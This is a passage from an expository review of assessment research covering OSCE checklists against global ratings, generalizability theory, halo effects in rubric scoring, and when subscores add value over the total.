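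The best-known evidence that checklists can penalize experienced doctors is *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* by Hodges, Regehr and colleagues (1999). According to Mahmoud (2023), in *A Comparison of Checklist and Domain-Based Ratings*, experienced family physicians in this study scored significantly lower than residents and medical students on checklists, but significantly higher on the more holistic ratings. If doctors improve with years of practice, the checklist scores ranked the groups in the wrong order.

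The physicians may have lost points partly because they skipped steps and partly because they were out of practice at taking examinations. Mahmoud describes a study by McIlroy and colleagues in which students who expected a checklist asked many closed questions and did better on the checklist, while students who expected global ratings asked more open questions and did better on those. Medical students practise for checklists, unlike physicians long out of school. Experience is also an imperfect standard of quality, since a doctor may skip a question out of habit when the answer would have mattered.

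The surgical results do not show the same reversal. Among the residents in Regehr and colleagues' study, who had one to six years of training, checklist scores alone accounted for 58 percent of the variance in training level. Adding the global ratings raised this to 71 percent. The checklists therefore captured much of the growth in skill, and the global ratings captured some that the checklists missed. Similarly, Ilgen and colleagues' review found that the two instruments usually separated training levels about equally well, and when one did better, it was typically the global scale.

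Wood and Pugh (2019) challenged the claim that checklists penalize expertise, noting that it rested mainly on a study with two psychiatry stations. They examined 27 stations taken by internal medicine residents in their first four years of training. Checklist and global scores rose equally with training at 13 stations, and global ratings rose while checklist scores did not at only one. This is strong evidence against a general rule that checklists miss growing expertise, but the residents were still trainees. A penalty could appear later, once doctors have seen enough patients to take shortcuts safely. Experienced clinicians may well lose points on long history-taking checklists, but there is little sign that residents do.

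### Choosing better items

Defenders of checklists can reply that the problem is long lists of everything a doctor might do. In *Clinically Discriminating Checklists Versus Thoroughness Checklists*, Yudkowsky, Park and colleagues (2014) tested this with 155 fourth-year medical students and six standardized-patient cases, each with a checklist of about 20 items. Four clinicians identified the items that helped distinguish between competing diagnoses, and the researchers compared scores on this subset with scores on the full list.

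| Measure | Full checklist | Diagnostic items only |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of recording (kappa) | .75 | .84 |
| Average item discrimination | .28 | .42 |
| Internal consistency | .80 | .92 |
| Generalizability | .50 | .53 |

Item discrimination, or how well an item separates strong students from weak ones, rose by half. Internal consistency also improved, even though having fewer items normally lowers it. This is good evidence that many of the deleted items added more noise than information. The small change in generalizability is less encouraging, because it suggests that a student's total would depend almost as much as before on which cases came up. The study had no global ratings for comparison and no experienced physicians, so it can't show that a shorter checklist removes the expert penalty. A shorter checklist should at least reduce the penalty, since experts are less likely to skip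 questions on which the diagnosis depends.

Examiners can also give important items more weight. Homer, Fuller and Hallam (2020), in *Shining a spotlight on scoring in the OSCE*, object that much of the research treats every checklist as a list of yes-or-no items. Their medical school in Leeds combines small steps into larger items, some with three levels, and gives more marks to the important ones. Rescoring one final-year examination with simple, nearly equal weights changed whether eight candidates, or 3 percent, had to sit further stations. They put this at about 30 percent of borderline candidates, but that assumes a tenth of the candidates were borderline and all eight were among them.

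Homer and colleagues also found that weighted scores matched the examiners' global grades more closely. They treat this as a sign of quality, which it is only if the global grades are right. A checklist with graded, weighted items for whole parts of a consultation is much more like a global rating scale than a traditional checklist is, so its success partly supports the use of broader judgments.

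*Competence by Design* (2024) describes certifying bodies that have gone further and replaced checklists with global rating scales in specialty examinations. They reasoned that scoring for completeness may suit junior learners better than doctors seeking certification. That makes sense if the checklist would be a long list of routine questions. But the candidates are usually finishing residency, and Wood and Pugh's results give little reason to think that a good checklist would underrate them.

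## How much score variation comes from raters, tasks and occasions

A pupil's mark depends partly on who reads the essay, and it might have been different on another topic or another day. An OSCE reduces this kind of luck by using many stations, but a teacher who grades a single essay can't. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book, is a way to estimate how much of the variation in scores comes from each source. A school can use these estimates to decide whether to spend money on more raters or more tasks.

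### Splitting the variation into parts

Classical test theory, the older approach, treats every score as a true score plus a single error. Brennan (1992), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory*, explains how to divide that error. If every pupil writes on the same topics and the same raters score every essay (a crossed design), the variance of the individual scores splits into seven components.

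| Component | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Person | Some pupils write better than others across all topics and raters |
| Task | Some topics are harder for everyone |
| Rater | Some raters are harsher on everyone |
| Person-task | Different pupils do well on different topics |
| Person-rater | A rater favours certain pupils' writing, whatever the topic |
| Task-rater | A rater is unusually harsh on one topic |
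| Residual | Everything else, such as a rater's liking for one particular essay |

The person component is the variance of pupils' universe scores. A universe score is the average a pupil would get over every task and rater that the investigator would accept, and it corresponds to the true score in classical test theory. The investigator has to decide which tasks and raters to accept. In Brennan's example, one investigator accepts only college instructors with doctorates in English, while another is interested in high school teachers. Results from the first group may be of little use to the second investigator.

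The generalizability coefficient measures how well average scores rank pupils:

generalizability coefficient = person ÷ (person + person-task ÷ n(t) + person-rater ÷ n(r) + residual ÷ (n(t) × n(r)))

Each name stands for a variance component, n(t) is the number of tasks, and n(r) is the number of raters who score each task. Averaging over four tasks divides the person-task variance by four. The formula leaves out task difficulty and rater severity because a hard topic or a harsh rater lowers everyone's score equally, so the ranking stays the same.

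Task difficulty and rater severity do affect absolute decisions, such as who passes. For these, researchers use the dependability coefficient, which adds task ÷ n(t), rater ÷ n(r) and task-rater ÷ (n(t) × n(r)) to the denominator of the generalizability coefficient, so it can never be the higher of the two. The dependability and generalizability coefficients differ in the same way as the intraclass correlations for absolute agreement and for consistency.

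### A worked example

Take these invented variance components: person .30, person-task .40, person-rater .02 and residual .28.

| Design | Readings per pupil | Calculation | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task, one rater | 1 | .30 ÷ (.30 + .40 + .02 + .28) | .30 |
| One task, four raters | 4 | .30 ÷ (.30 + .40 + .005 + .07) | .39 |
| Four tasks, one rater for all of them | 4 | .30 ÷ (.30 + .10 + .02 + .07) | .61 |
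| Four tasks, four raters for each | 16 | .30 ÷ (.30 + .10 + .005 + .0175) | .71 |

The two designs with four readings need the same amount of marking, and both cut the residual from .28 to .07. Using four essays also cuts the error due to the pupil's luck with the topic from .40 to .10, but having four raters read one essay doesn't reduce it. The result is slightly better still, at .63, if a different rater reads each of the four essays.

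For a pass mark, we also need the variance components for task difficulty and rater severity. If these are .10 and .05, and the task-by-rater component is zero, the design with four tasks and one rater has a dependability coefficient of .53 instead of .61. Most of the drop comes from rater severity, because the same rater scores all four essays.

A school that checked only inter-rater reliability would greatly overestimate how reliable its scores are. Brennan (2000), in *Performance Assessments From the Perspective of Generalizability Theory*, points out that when two raters score the same task, their correlation includes person-task variance as if it were variance in skill. A pupil who gets a lucky topic scores higher with both raters. In the invented example, the correlation would be about (.30 + .40) ÷ 1.00, or .70, while the coefficient for generalizing beyond that topic is .30.

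### Science, mathematics and military tasks

The best-known estimates come from Shavelson, Gao and Baxter (1993), in *Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments*. In their science study, pupils found out which paper towel absorbed the most water, worked out what was inside sealed electrical boxes, and tested whether sow bugs prefer damp or dry places. In the mathematics study, one task was to describe a green rectangle over the telephone so that a friend could draw it. The researchers also analyzed a California science assessment and tests of job skills in the Navy and Marine Corps.

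| People tested | Type of score | Person-task share of variance | Coefficient, one task and one rater | Tasks needed for about .80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 pupils, science | Points for procedure and conclusion | 82% | .15 | 23 |
| 105 pupils, mathematics | Six-point holistic scale | 49% | .21 | 15 |
| 120 pupils, California science | Scale from 0 to 4 | 48% | .32 | 8 |
| 26 Navy machinists | Share of steps done correctly | 60% | .19 | 17 |
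| 150 Marine riflemen | Share of steps done correctly | 55% | .12 | 35 |

Person-task variance was the largest source of error in every group. The military examiners used checklists and the mathematics raters used a holistic scale, so the problem occurs with both kinds of rubric. But the table can't show which kind makes it worse, because the people and tasks also differed.

Brennan reports all the variance components for the California assessment, in which pupils spent about 15 minutes at each of five stations and three raters scored everything. Person variance was .298, person-task .493, task .092 and residual .148, and the other three components totaled .005. Five tasks with three raters give a coefficient of .73. Ten tasks with one rater give .82 and require ten readings per pupil instead of 15, but testing time doubles to two and a half hours.

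Shavelson and colleagues conclude that one well-trained rater may be enough. This is reasonable advice for a test with many tasks, because each new task also adds a new reading, which helps average out disagreements between raters. But the tiny rater components do not mean that the raters always agreed. If two raters disagree about one pupil's rock experiment, and neither is generally harsher, the disagreement goes into the residual. By Brennan's formula, two California raters scoring the same task would correlate at about .84, so they did disagree somewhat.

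Which pupils did well varied greatly from box to box, even though the six sealed boxes are very similar puzzles. Shavelson and colleagues gave this result in reply to defenders of performance tests, who had objected that the tasks were too different from one another. The analysis couldn't separate the pupils' uneven performance from random error, so it probably overstates the unevenness. Still, test designers can't easily fix the problem by making tasks more alike, and the test would then cover less of the subject.

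Averaging scores across a school doesn't remove the need for several tasks. In the California data, differences between schools made up only 7 percent of the variance. To rank schools with a coefficient of about .80, the state would have to test 25 pupils per school on ten tasks, or 100 pupils on five.

### The same task on another day

In most studies, pupils do each task only once, so a low score could mean that a pupil is bad at the task or just did badly that day. Shavelson and colleagues had 26 pupils do the paper towel and sow bug tasks in May and again in October, and two raters scored the pupils' notebooks.

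| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Person | 4% |
| Person-task | 32% |
| Person-task-occasion | 59% |
| Everything else, including raters | About 5% |

The largest component was person-task-occasion, meaning that a pupil might do better on the towels task in May and on the sow bugs task in October. The person-occasion component was about zero, so pupils did not have generally good or bad days. The coefficient for one task, one rater and one occasion was .04, so a single score was nearly useless for ranking these pupils.

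That figure is unusually low partly because the pupils had similar average scores, around 4.5 out of 6, which left little person variance to detect. The sample was also very small, and five months is long enough for some pupils to learn more than others. The exact percentages are therefore weak evidence about other tests.

The study is better evidence that researchers can misread person-task variance. If the pupils had done the tasks only in May, the 59 percent and the 32 percent would have appeared as a single person-task component of about 91 percent. Cronbach and others raised this problem in 1997. In *Note on sources of sampling variability in science performance assessments* (1999), Shavelson and colleagues took it up when they reappraised their earlier conclusion about tasks. Setting more tasks helps in either case, because averaging over tasks reduces both components. Repeating the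 same task on another day would reduce only the person-task-occasion component.

According to Brennan, few studies include a second occasion because it is expensive and hard to organize. He notes that scores can depend on the day of marking as well as the day of testing, since raters may change their standards over time.

### Writing and speaking

*Sampling Variability and Generalizability of Work Keys Listening and Writing Scores* (Gao, 1996) analyzed a test of job skills in which people listened to six recorded messages and wrote a summary of each. Three raters scored the summaries for listening, meaning how accurate and complete the information was. Another group scored the same summaries for writing quality. The percentages below are for 167 people who each took two forms of the test.

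| Source of variance | Listening score | Writing score |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 21% | 46% |
| Task | 22% | 1% |
| Person-task | 38% | 29% |
| Raters, apart from the residual | 1% | 3% |
| Test form | 5% | 2% |
| Residual | 13% | 18% |

The message people heard affected their writing scores less than their listening scores. A person who writes clear sentences can probably do so about many subjects, while the accuracy of a summary depends heavily on the message. Gao found a similar pattern in a second sample of 89 people. *Generalizability Analyses of Work Keys Listening and Writing Tests* (Brennan, Gao and Colton, 1995), which used data from an earlier year, also found that people differed more in writing than in listening.

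Raters mattered more for the writing score than for the listening score. On one form with six tasks, adding a second rater reduced the standard error (the typical size of the measurement error) by about 15 percent for writing and 7 percent for listening. With two raters, going from four tasks to six reduced it by roughly a sixth for both scores.

The rule for combining the ratings also affected reliability. To reach level 3, for example, a person needed at least nine of their 12 ratings to be 3 or higher. Dependability across the two forms was .68 for these writing levels, compared with .82 for the plain average of the ratings. Rounding the average to a whole number lowered its dependability to .71, so most of the loss seems to come from reporting a few broad levels. For listening, dependability was .41 for the levels, .50 for the rounded average and .56 for the plain average.

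Scores for school writing can depend even more on the task. Bouwer, Béguin and colleagues (2015), in *Effect of genre on the generalizability of writing scores*, had 67 Dutch pupils aged 11 and 12 write three texts in each of four genres, including letters to companies and adventure stories. Panels of three raters scored each text holistically by comparing it with an average example. The panels' reliability was between .73 and .86, depending on the task, yet only 10 percent of the variance in scores reflected general writing skill. Bouwer and colleagues recommend at least 12 texts per pupil, three in each genre, with two raters for each text. Few schools could collect and score that many texts for a routine grade, but a school that tests only persuasive letters could still draw conclusions about how well its pupils write them.

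In'nami and Koizumi (2016), in *Task and rater effects in L2 speaking and writing*, pooled 28 speaking and 22 writing datasets from tests of second-language learners. Tasks and their interactions accounted for more of the variance than raters and their interactions did. Unlike in the Dutch study, differences between the people tested accounted for most of the variance. One likely reason is that language tests often include both beginners and fluent speakers, who differ from each other much more than pupils in the same school year do.

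Bouwer and colleagues also cite a 2009 meta-analysis by Huang, in which person-task interactions accounted for about a quarter of the variance in performance scores and task difficulty for about a tenth. They report that Yong-Won Lee and Robert Kantor likewise consider adding tasks more efficient than adding raters. Lee and Kantor tested possible writing tasks for the TOEFL English examination in *Dependability of New ESL Writing Test Scores*.

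### When raters matter more

Trained raters often add little variance because a testing programme can control much of what they do. They read the same texts, use the same level descriptions, and practise on sample papers until their scores are close. Rater training cannot change the fact that one pupil knows about batteries and another about insects, so pupils' scores can still depend on the task. Brennan similarly writes that testers can often find ways to improve rater reliability but have no comparable methods for tasks.

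Raters can account for much of the variation in scores when they lack training and clear criteria. Brennan cites Starch and Elliott's studies, in which the teachers had neither training nor an agreed rubric. The novices in the veterinary study gave unreliable scores even with a checklist. Bouwer and colleagues' raters, mostly student teachers with only a short training session, had average individual reliabilities between .49 and .68, so the researchers needed panels of three.

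Portfolios are another exception. Raters tend to agree less when pupils choose their own topics or hand in different kinds of work. Brennan attributes this largely to the formula, because when each pupil does a different task, luck with the task counts as error instead of raising the correlation. But if both raters read the same portfolio, the pupil's choice of work affects both scores and should still raise the correlation. A simpler explanation is that raters must decide for themselves how to apply one general rubric to a poem, a laboratory report and a letter.

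Published agreement figures can also overstate how well raters agree. Many programmes bring in a third rater when the first two differ by more than one point, so the final pair of ratings rarely shows a large disagreement.

A school that uses one rater and one task can use the variance components to decide whether to add a second rater or a second task. Either choice halves the residual variance. For ranking pupils, the second task is therefore better if person-task variance is larger than person-rater variance, and the second rater is better if it is smaller. All the pupil and job-skills data above favour the second task, but a school with untrained raters and vague criteria shouldn't assume the same is true of its own scores.

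### What this means for choosing a rubric

A better rubric can reduce disagreement between raters, but it cannot make up for having too few tasks. With one task, the generalizability coefficient cannot exceed person variance ÷ (person variance + person-task variance), even if the raters agree perfectly. For the California science assessment, this limit is .38, compared with a coefficient of .32 for one ordinary rater. Adding a second task with the same rubric and rater would raise the coefficient to .48. The one-task limit also applies to an AI grader that always gives the same work the same score.

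A school that can afford one more reading per pupil should therefore usually have each pupil write a second essay instead of paying a second person to read the first. If a long analytic rubric takes raters so long to use that the school has to drop a task, the scores will probably become less reliable overall, even if raters agree more.

The choice of rubric could also affect how much scores depend on the task. In the speaking data, In'nami and Koizumi found that person-task interactions were larger with analytic scoring and with criteria about task-specific language features. This may be because a narrow criterion, such as correct use of the past tense, measures something that one task requires constantly and another hardly at all. But this comparison is between different tests, and the organizations that chose analytic rubrics may also have chosen more varied tasks. Gao found that variance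 components for the same texts can differ greatly when raters look for different things, but that study compared two skills, not two types of rubric.

Brennan notes that most studies use only one rubric, so few can settle the question. The clinical studies of checklists and global ratings come closest. For essays, a proper test would have the same pupils write on several topics, assign trained raters at random to an analytic or a holistic rubric, and report all the variance components for each group.

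## Halo effects in criterion-by-criterion scores

In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike argued that people find it very hard to rate several qualities of the same person separately. He was looking at a 1915 study in which ratings of a man's intelligence, industry, technical skill and reliability all correlated highly, and to about the same degree. *Common Structural Design Features of Rubrics May Represent a Threat to Validity* (Humphry and Heldsinger, 2014) quotes his explanation of this effect, which he called a halo: raters tended to think of a person as generally good or generally inferior, and this feeling influenced every rating.

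High correlations between criteria aren't always a rater's mistake, though. Someone who reads a lot may well spell better and organize an essay better. Researchers call the correlation true halo when the qualities really go together in the work, and illusory halo when it comes from the rater's judgment. The same set of scores can contain both.

Kim (2020), in *Effects of rating criteria order on the halo effect*, describes three causes of illusory halo that Fisicaro and Lance proposed in 1990. The pupil's essay about starting school at nine can illustrate them. A rater who likes the essay as a whole may raise its organization score from 2 to 3. Another may love the line about being asleep with open eyes and raise all the other scores because of it. A third may not understand the difference between "ideas" and "organization" and so score the same thing twice.

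### Why a high correlation is not enough

Suppose half the variance in each rating comes from the essay and half is error. The correlation between one rater's scores on two criteria is then:

½ × correlation between the two qualities + ½ × correlation between the rater's two errors

Two invented raters show the problem.

| | Correlation between qualities | Correlation between errors | Correlation if one person scores both criteria | Correlation if separate people score them |
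|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A's essays | .80 | 0 | .40 | .40 |
| Rater B's essays | .40 | .40 | .40 | .20 |

Rater A has no illusory halo and rater B has a good deal, but the correlation between the two criteria is the same in both raters' scores. The difference appears only when separate people score the two criteria and their errors are unrelated.

Observed correlations between ratings are also a poor guide to the actual correlations between the qualities being rated, known as true halo. In *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?*, people rated sets of videotapes that varied widely in true halo. This variation had only a small effect on the correlations between their ratings, which reliably reflected only extreme differences.

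### A separate rater for each criterion

Lai, Wolfe and Vickers (2015), in *Differentiation of Illusory and True Halo in Writing Scores*, compared raters who each scored one criterion with raters who scored all of them. Their earlier report, *Halo Effects and Analytic Scoring* (2012), gives most of the details. Six groups of 40 trained raters scored 2,000 responses to a seventh-grade writing task on a scale from 0 to 3. Four groups scored one criterion each: development of ideas, organization, voice (how engaging and expressive the writing is) or conventions. The fifth group scored all four criteria, and the sixth gave a single holistic score. Two randomly chosen raters from each group scored each essay, and the researchers added the two raters' scores.

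| Pair of criteria | Separate raters | Same raters | Highest possible for the same raters if their errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development and organization | .56 | .73 | .62 |
| Development and voice | .59 | .71 | .58 |
| Organization and voice | .63 | .75 | .60 |
| Development and conventions | .42 | .55 | .63 |
| Organization and conventions | .52 | .65 | .65 |
| Voice and conventions | .50 | .62 | .61 |

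Every pair of criteria correlated more highly when the same people scored both. Lai and colleagues estimate that halo may account for 16 to 24 percent of these correlations.

The last column, calculated from the report's figures for rater reliability, gives further evidence. Raters who scored all four criteria agreed with each other so poorly on each one that, if their errors on organization and voice were independent, the two scores could correlate at no more than about .60, even if both criteria measured the same quality. The actual correlation was .75, so the errors must have been correlated. The researchers did not assign raters to groups at random, but this argument doesn't depend on comparing the groups.

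Much of the halo was probably true, because most of the correlation remained when separate people scored the criteria. But Eckes and Jin (2022), in *Detecting Illusory Halo Effects in Rater-Mediated Assessment*, note that separate raters may react the same way to the same feature of an essay. If a striking first sentence raises all four raters' scores, the comparison counts its influence as true halo. The estimate of 16 to 24 percent may therefore be too low.

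Lai and colleagues also used factor analysis to find out how many distinct qualities the raters had measured, leaving out the group that scored all four criteria. The statistical indices disagreed. One favoured four factors, while another could not separate a one-factor model from a two-factor model. In the four-factor model, however, organization and voice correlated at .99 after correction for measurement error, so they were practically the same thing. The researchers concluded that raters could distinguish at most two qualities, conventions and everything else, and even these correlated at .85. The result comes from a single writing task and a scale with only four levels, so it doesn't show that organization and voice are inseparable in all writing. (Deciding whether to report a subscore takes a further statistical test, which also considers how reliable the subscore is.)

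Another of their models is harder to believe. It divides the scores into variance from the criterion, variance from the scoring method and error. The method part was large even for raters who scored only one criterion, and it correlated at .91 with the method part for raters who scored all four. Lai and colleagues found this odd. Both parts probably consist mostly of general writing quality, which would affect scores from any competent rater. If so, the model counts a lot of true halo as illusory halo, and its estimate of −.11 for the correlation between development and conventions is far too low.

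### Looking for halo in ordinary scores

Few testing programmes can pay for a separate rater for each criterion, so researchers have looked for signs of halo in ordinary scores. Many of them use the many-facet Rasch model, which predicts each score from the writer's ability, the difficulty of the criterion and the severity of the rater:

ln(chance of score k ÷ chance of score k − 1) = ability − criterion difficulty − step difficulty − rater severity

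The step difficulty is how hard it is to get from score k − 1 to score k on that criterion. Suppose a writer has an ability of 2, and the criterion and the step from 3 to 4 each have a difficulty of 0.5. If the rater's severity is 1, the right side is 0, and the rater is equally likely to give a 3 or a 4. If the severity is 0, the right side is 1, and a 4 is about 2.7 times as likely as a 3.

The residual is the actual score minus the predicted score. If a rater judges each criterion separately, the residuals for an essay should be roughly unrelated. If an essay's residuals are usually all positive or all negative, the rater may be working from a general impression.

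Residuals can also correlate when there is no halo effect. The model gives each writer only one ability, so a writer with excellent grammar and vocabulary but dull ideas will tend to have positive residuals on both language criteria. And if only one person reads each essay, the model can't distinguish a rater who overrates the whole essay from a writer who is better.

Researchers often summarize a rater's residuals in a fit statistic, which is close to 1 when the residuals are about as large as the model predicts. Eckes and Jin explain that this is an awkward test for halo because a halo can push the statistic in either direction. A rater with a strong halo gives flat sets of scores, such as 3, 3, 3 and 3. If the criteria are about equally difficult, the model also predicts flat scores, so the residuals are small and the statistic falls below 1. But if some criteria are much harder than others,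 the model predicts uneven scores, so flat scores leave larger residuals and the statistic rises above 1.

Jin and Chiu (2022), in *A mixture Rasch facets model for rater's illusory halo effects*, sort raters into two classes. Each criterion has its own difficulty for normal raters, while all the criteria share one difficulty for halo raters. The model estimates how likely each rater is to belong to the halo class. In a simulation, it classified more than 99 percent of raters correctly, but real raters behave much less regularly than simulated ones.

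Eckes and Jin tried the model on two sets of scores from TestDaF, a German-language exam for foreign applicants to German universities. In the set scored on three criteria, only one of 18 raters looked at all like a halo rater, with a probability of .74. In the set scored on nine criteria, three of 12 raters had a probability of at least .95 of being halo raters. The model did not fit either set better than the ordinary Rasch model, and switching models changed candidates' ranks by only about one place on average.

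This suggests that halo did little to distort the rankings, but the method could have missed some of it. Raters scored only about 30 to 36 essays each on average, and many of the criteria were similar in difficulty. The model's definition of halo is also narrow, because it covers only raters who treat every criterion as equally hard. A rater could always score grammar a point below content and still let a general impression push both scores up or down. The model would probably class this rater as normal.

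The time raters spend could also help identify halo, and onscreen marking systems record it automatically. *Human ratings take time* set out a way to analyze scores and rating times together, and *Does Rating Time Predict Illusory Halo?* (2026), published in April in the *Journal of Educational and Behavioral Statistics*, includes rating times in the analysis of halo. A rater who gives five identical scores in ten seconds probably made only one judgment, while one who takes several minutes may have judged each criterion separately. But speed alone would be weak evidence of halo, because an experienced rater can be both fast and careful, and a very weak essay may deserve the lowest score on every criterion.

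### When the rubric makes the scores alike

The rubric can also cause flat scores. Humphry and Heldsinger studied a Western Australian test in which about 200 raters scored stories by some 87,000 pupils each year. The rubric was a grid with nine criteria, including an overall judgment, and seven of the nine were scored from 0 to 7.

Total writing scores for tens of thousands of pupils bunched around 9, 18 and 27, the totals for all 1s, all 2s and all 3s, so the test in effect sorted pupils into three groups. About 55 percent of pupils received the same score on at least seven of the nine criteria. Reading and mathematics scores for the same pupils did not bunch in this way.

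The researchers first suspected that each rater's overall judgment was influencing the other scores. They then had nine people score each of 632 stories, one criterion per person, without seeing each other's scores, and were surprised to find that the pattern remained.

The researchers then examined the rubric's wording. Level 2 for form required a story with a beginning and a complication, while level 2 for text organization required two or more connected ideas. A story that meets the form description almost automatically meets the one for text organization. The researchers removed overlaps like this and tried the new wording on 300 stories, but it helped only modestly.

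Finally, they stopped giving most criteria the same number of levels. A team compared about 100 pieces of writing and described only the differences in quality they could see. Vocabulary got seven levels and paragraphing three. The new rubric had ten criteria and a maximum of 42 points instead of 60. Total scores then formed one smooth peak for three years in a row, after five years of bunching under the old rubric.

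Humphry and Heldsinger argue that giving every criterion the same number of levels forces raters to make distinctions they can't see. A rater who can recognize only three kinds of paragraphing but has to choose from eight levels may repeat the level already given for another criterion. This could also explain why using separate raters didn't solve the problem. If the level 2 descriptions all fit a typical young child's story, nine raters may each choose level 2.

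However, the smooth peak could have appeared even if raters were still not judging each criterion separately. A rater might form a single impression of a story, from 0 to 100, and convert it into every score. If every criterion has the same number of evenly spaced levels, all the scores go up at the same points, so the totals bunch. If the number of levels differs, paragraphing might go up at 33 and 67, and narrative structure at 20, 40, 60 and 80, so the totals would rise gradually instead of bunching.

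The reliability figures suggest that scores on the criteria were still closely correlated. Internal consistency fell only from .96 to .94. By the Spearman-Brown formula, this corresponds to a fall in the average correlation between criteria from about .73 to .61. These are rough estimates, and some of the remaining correlation must be true halo, since the pupils ranged from third to seventh grade. In a separate study, scores from the new rubric correlated at .92 with a ranking that judges produced by comparing stories in pairs. This supports the total score, but not the scores on single criteria.

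The redesign also changed the wording and the number of criteria, so it can't isolate the effect of unequal levels. It is still good evidence against giving every criterion the same number of levels just to make a neat table. Australia later based its national writing rubric on the new version.

### The order of the judgments

In the study by Lai and colleagues, organization seemed to contribute most to the halo and conventions least. The researchers had trained raters to score organization second and conventions last, but hadn't recorded the order raters actually used, so they couldn't tell whether some criteria are naturally more influential or whether early judgments influence later ones.

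Eye-tracking research suggests that a criterion's position in a rubric matters. Kim reports that Winke and Lim found in 2015 that raters looked longest at the leftmost criterion in a rubric and least at the rightmost. Ballard (2017), in *The Effects of Primacy on Rater Cognition*, found that the order of criteria affected how much attention raters paid to each one, which in turn affected how severe they were and how well they agreed.

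Kim directly tested whether the order of the criteria affects halo. Eleven newly trained Korean raters scored 30 essays about smoking in restaurants for content, organization, vocabulary and language use. They did this three times, at least a week apart, with the criteria in standard, reverse and random order. They saw one criterion at a time and could not go back to change a score.

| Order of criteria | Average correlation between criteria | Average variance among an essay's scores |
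|---|---|---|
| Standard | .76 | 0.66 |
| Reverse | .79 | 0.56 |
| Random | .74 | 0.59 |

Kim concludes that random order slightly reduced halo, mainly because the criteria then differed more clearly in average difficulty. The table gives only mixed support for this. Less halo should mean lower correlations and more variance among an essay's scores. Random order produced the lowest correlations, but standard order produced the most variance. Two raters also showed signs of halo under all three orders, so raters' personal habits may matter more than the order of the criteria.

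The same study found a larger difference between the novices and four experienced teachers. Before the novices started, the teachers scored the essays on one criterion at a time, waiting at least a week between criteria and reading the essays in a new order each time. Their scores on different criteria correlated at between .23 and .61, compared with .60 to .90 for the novices. Scoring the criteria separately may explain much of this gap, but so may experience. The two can't be separated because no experienced teachers scored all the criteria in one sitting. The gap also raises doubts about Kim's Rasch indices, which showed no sizeable halo among the novices as a group. These indices mostly test whether the criteria differ in average difficulty, and criteria can differ in difficulty even when a general impression affects every score for an essay.

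Order also matters when raters give both a holistic score and analytic ones. In Singer and LeMahieu's *The Effect of Scoring Order* (2011), raters from the National Writing Project scored 257 middle-school papers either holistically first or analytically first. Other raters later gave the same papers only a holistic score or only analytic scores. When raters scored holistically first, their holistic scores were closer to those of the holistic-only raters. Scoring six separate qualities first apparently changes how a rater judges the whole paper.

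The comparison has some weaknesses, since only six people scored in the analytic-first order and the holistic-only raters worked three months later in a different place. Singer and LeMahieu recommend giving the holistic score first, which is sensible if that score matters most. But this order may harm the analytic scores, because a rater who has just written down an overall 4 has a general impression ready to apply to every criterion.

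### What the remedies cost

How hard a school should work to reduce halo depends on how it uses the scores. Illusory halo may do little harm if the school only ranks pupils by their totals. It can even make a rating more accurate. A rater who is unsure about an essay's organization may do better by relying on a sound general impression than by guessing, since good writers tend to organize well. Kim cites a 1989 meta-analysis by Murphy and Balzer in which halo was only weakly related to the accuracy of ratings. But a wrong impression distorts the scores on every criterion in the same direction, so the errors don't cancel in the total. Halo is also clearly harmful when a pupil wants to know what to work on, because it hides the differences between strengths and weaknesses.

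Training is the most common remedy, and Kim cites research in which it reduced bias more among new raters than among experienced ones. But Lai and colleagues trained all their raters and required them to pass a qualifying test, and those who scored four criteria still showed a halo effect.

Having a different rater score each criterion is the best protection against one person's general impression influencing all the scores, but with four criteria, four people have to read every essay instead of one. Most schools would do better to use those four readings on four different essays by each pupil. Separate raters also can't prevent a pupil's scores from being similar across criteria when the rubric itself is the cause.

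Separate passes need only one rater, who scores every essay on one criterion before starting the next. The rater still has to read each essay several times and may remember the first impression, which is why Kim left a week between passes. Random order requires marking software but adds no reading time, so a programme that already scores onscreen could try it, though the benefit is likely to be small. Unequal score levels don't add scoring time either, but a team first has to study enough real work to learn how many levels people can distinguish.

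If raters can distinguish only conventions from everything else, as Lai and colleagues found, a school that wants separate scores for feedback needs only two scoring passes, one for conventions and one for everything else. This would take twice the reading of an ordinary analytic rubric instead of four times.

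## When separate criterion scores tell more than the total

A pupil who gets a 4 for ideas and a 2 for organization will probably work on organization. That makes sense only if the 2 is better evidence about the pupil's organization than the total score. Testing specialists call a score for one part or criterion, reported beside the total, a subscore. In *When Can Subscores Have Value?*, Haberman (2008) proposed guidelines for deciding which subscores are worth reporting.

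Haberman's method starts from the true subscore, which is the average a pupil would get on one part of a test over many equivalent versions. A subscore has added value if it predicts the true subscore better than the total does. The total is often the better predictor, even though most of it comes from other parts of the test. Ten science questions, for example, are a small and noisy sample of a pupil's knowledge of the subject. If pupils who are good at science also tend to be good at mathematics, their answers to the mathematics questions are also evidence of how much science they know.

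### How the comparison works

Without any scores, the best guess for every pupil's true subscore is the group average. The mean squared error of this guess (the average of the squared misses) equals the variance of the true subscores. A prediction from a score should have a smaller error, and the proportional reduction in mean squared error, or PRMSE, measures how much smaller:

PRMSE = (error of guessing the average − error of the prediction) ÷ error of guessing the average

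The PRMSE is 0 if the score doesn't help predict the true subscore and 1 if the prediction is perfect. For a straight-line prediction, it equals the squared correlation between the two.

Sinharay, Puhan and Haberman (2011), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Subscores*, derive the value for each kind of score. The observed subscore is the true subscore plus unrelated error, so its squared correlation with the true subscore is true variance ÷ observed variance. This is the subscore's reliability. The observed total is likewise the true total plus unrelated error, which weakens its correlation with everything else. Its PRMSE is therefore:

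(correlation between true subscore and true total)² × reliability of the total

Suppose the subscore has a reliability of .70 and the total has a reliability of .90.

| Correlation between true subscore and true total | PRMSE from the subscore | PRMSE from the total | Better predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| .95 | .70 | .95² × .90 = .81 | Total |
| .80 | .70 | .80² × .90 = .58 | Subscore |

The two predictors tie at a correlation of about .88. Because the comparison is relative, a subscore with a reliability of .40 has added value if the total is an even worse predictor.

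The same statistic can measure how well an AI grader's scores predict students' estimated true scores. *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026) recommends this measure because it accounts for errors in the human scores, though it requires more than one human score for a response.

### An example with four subjects

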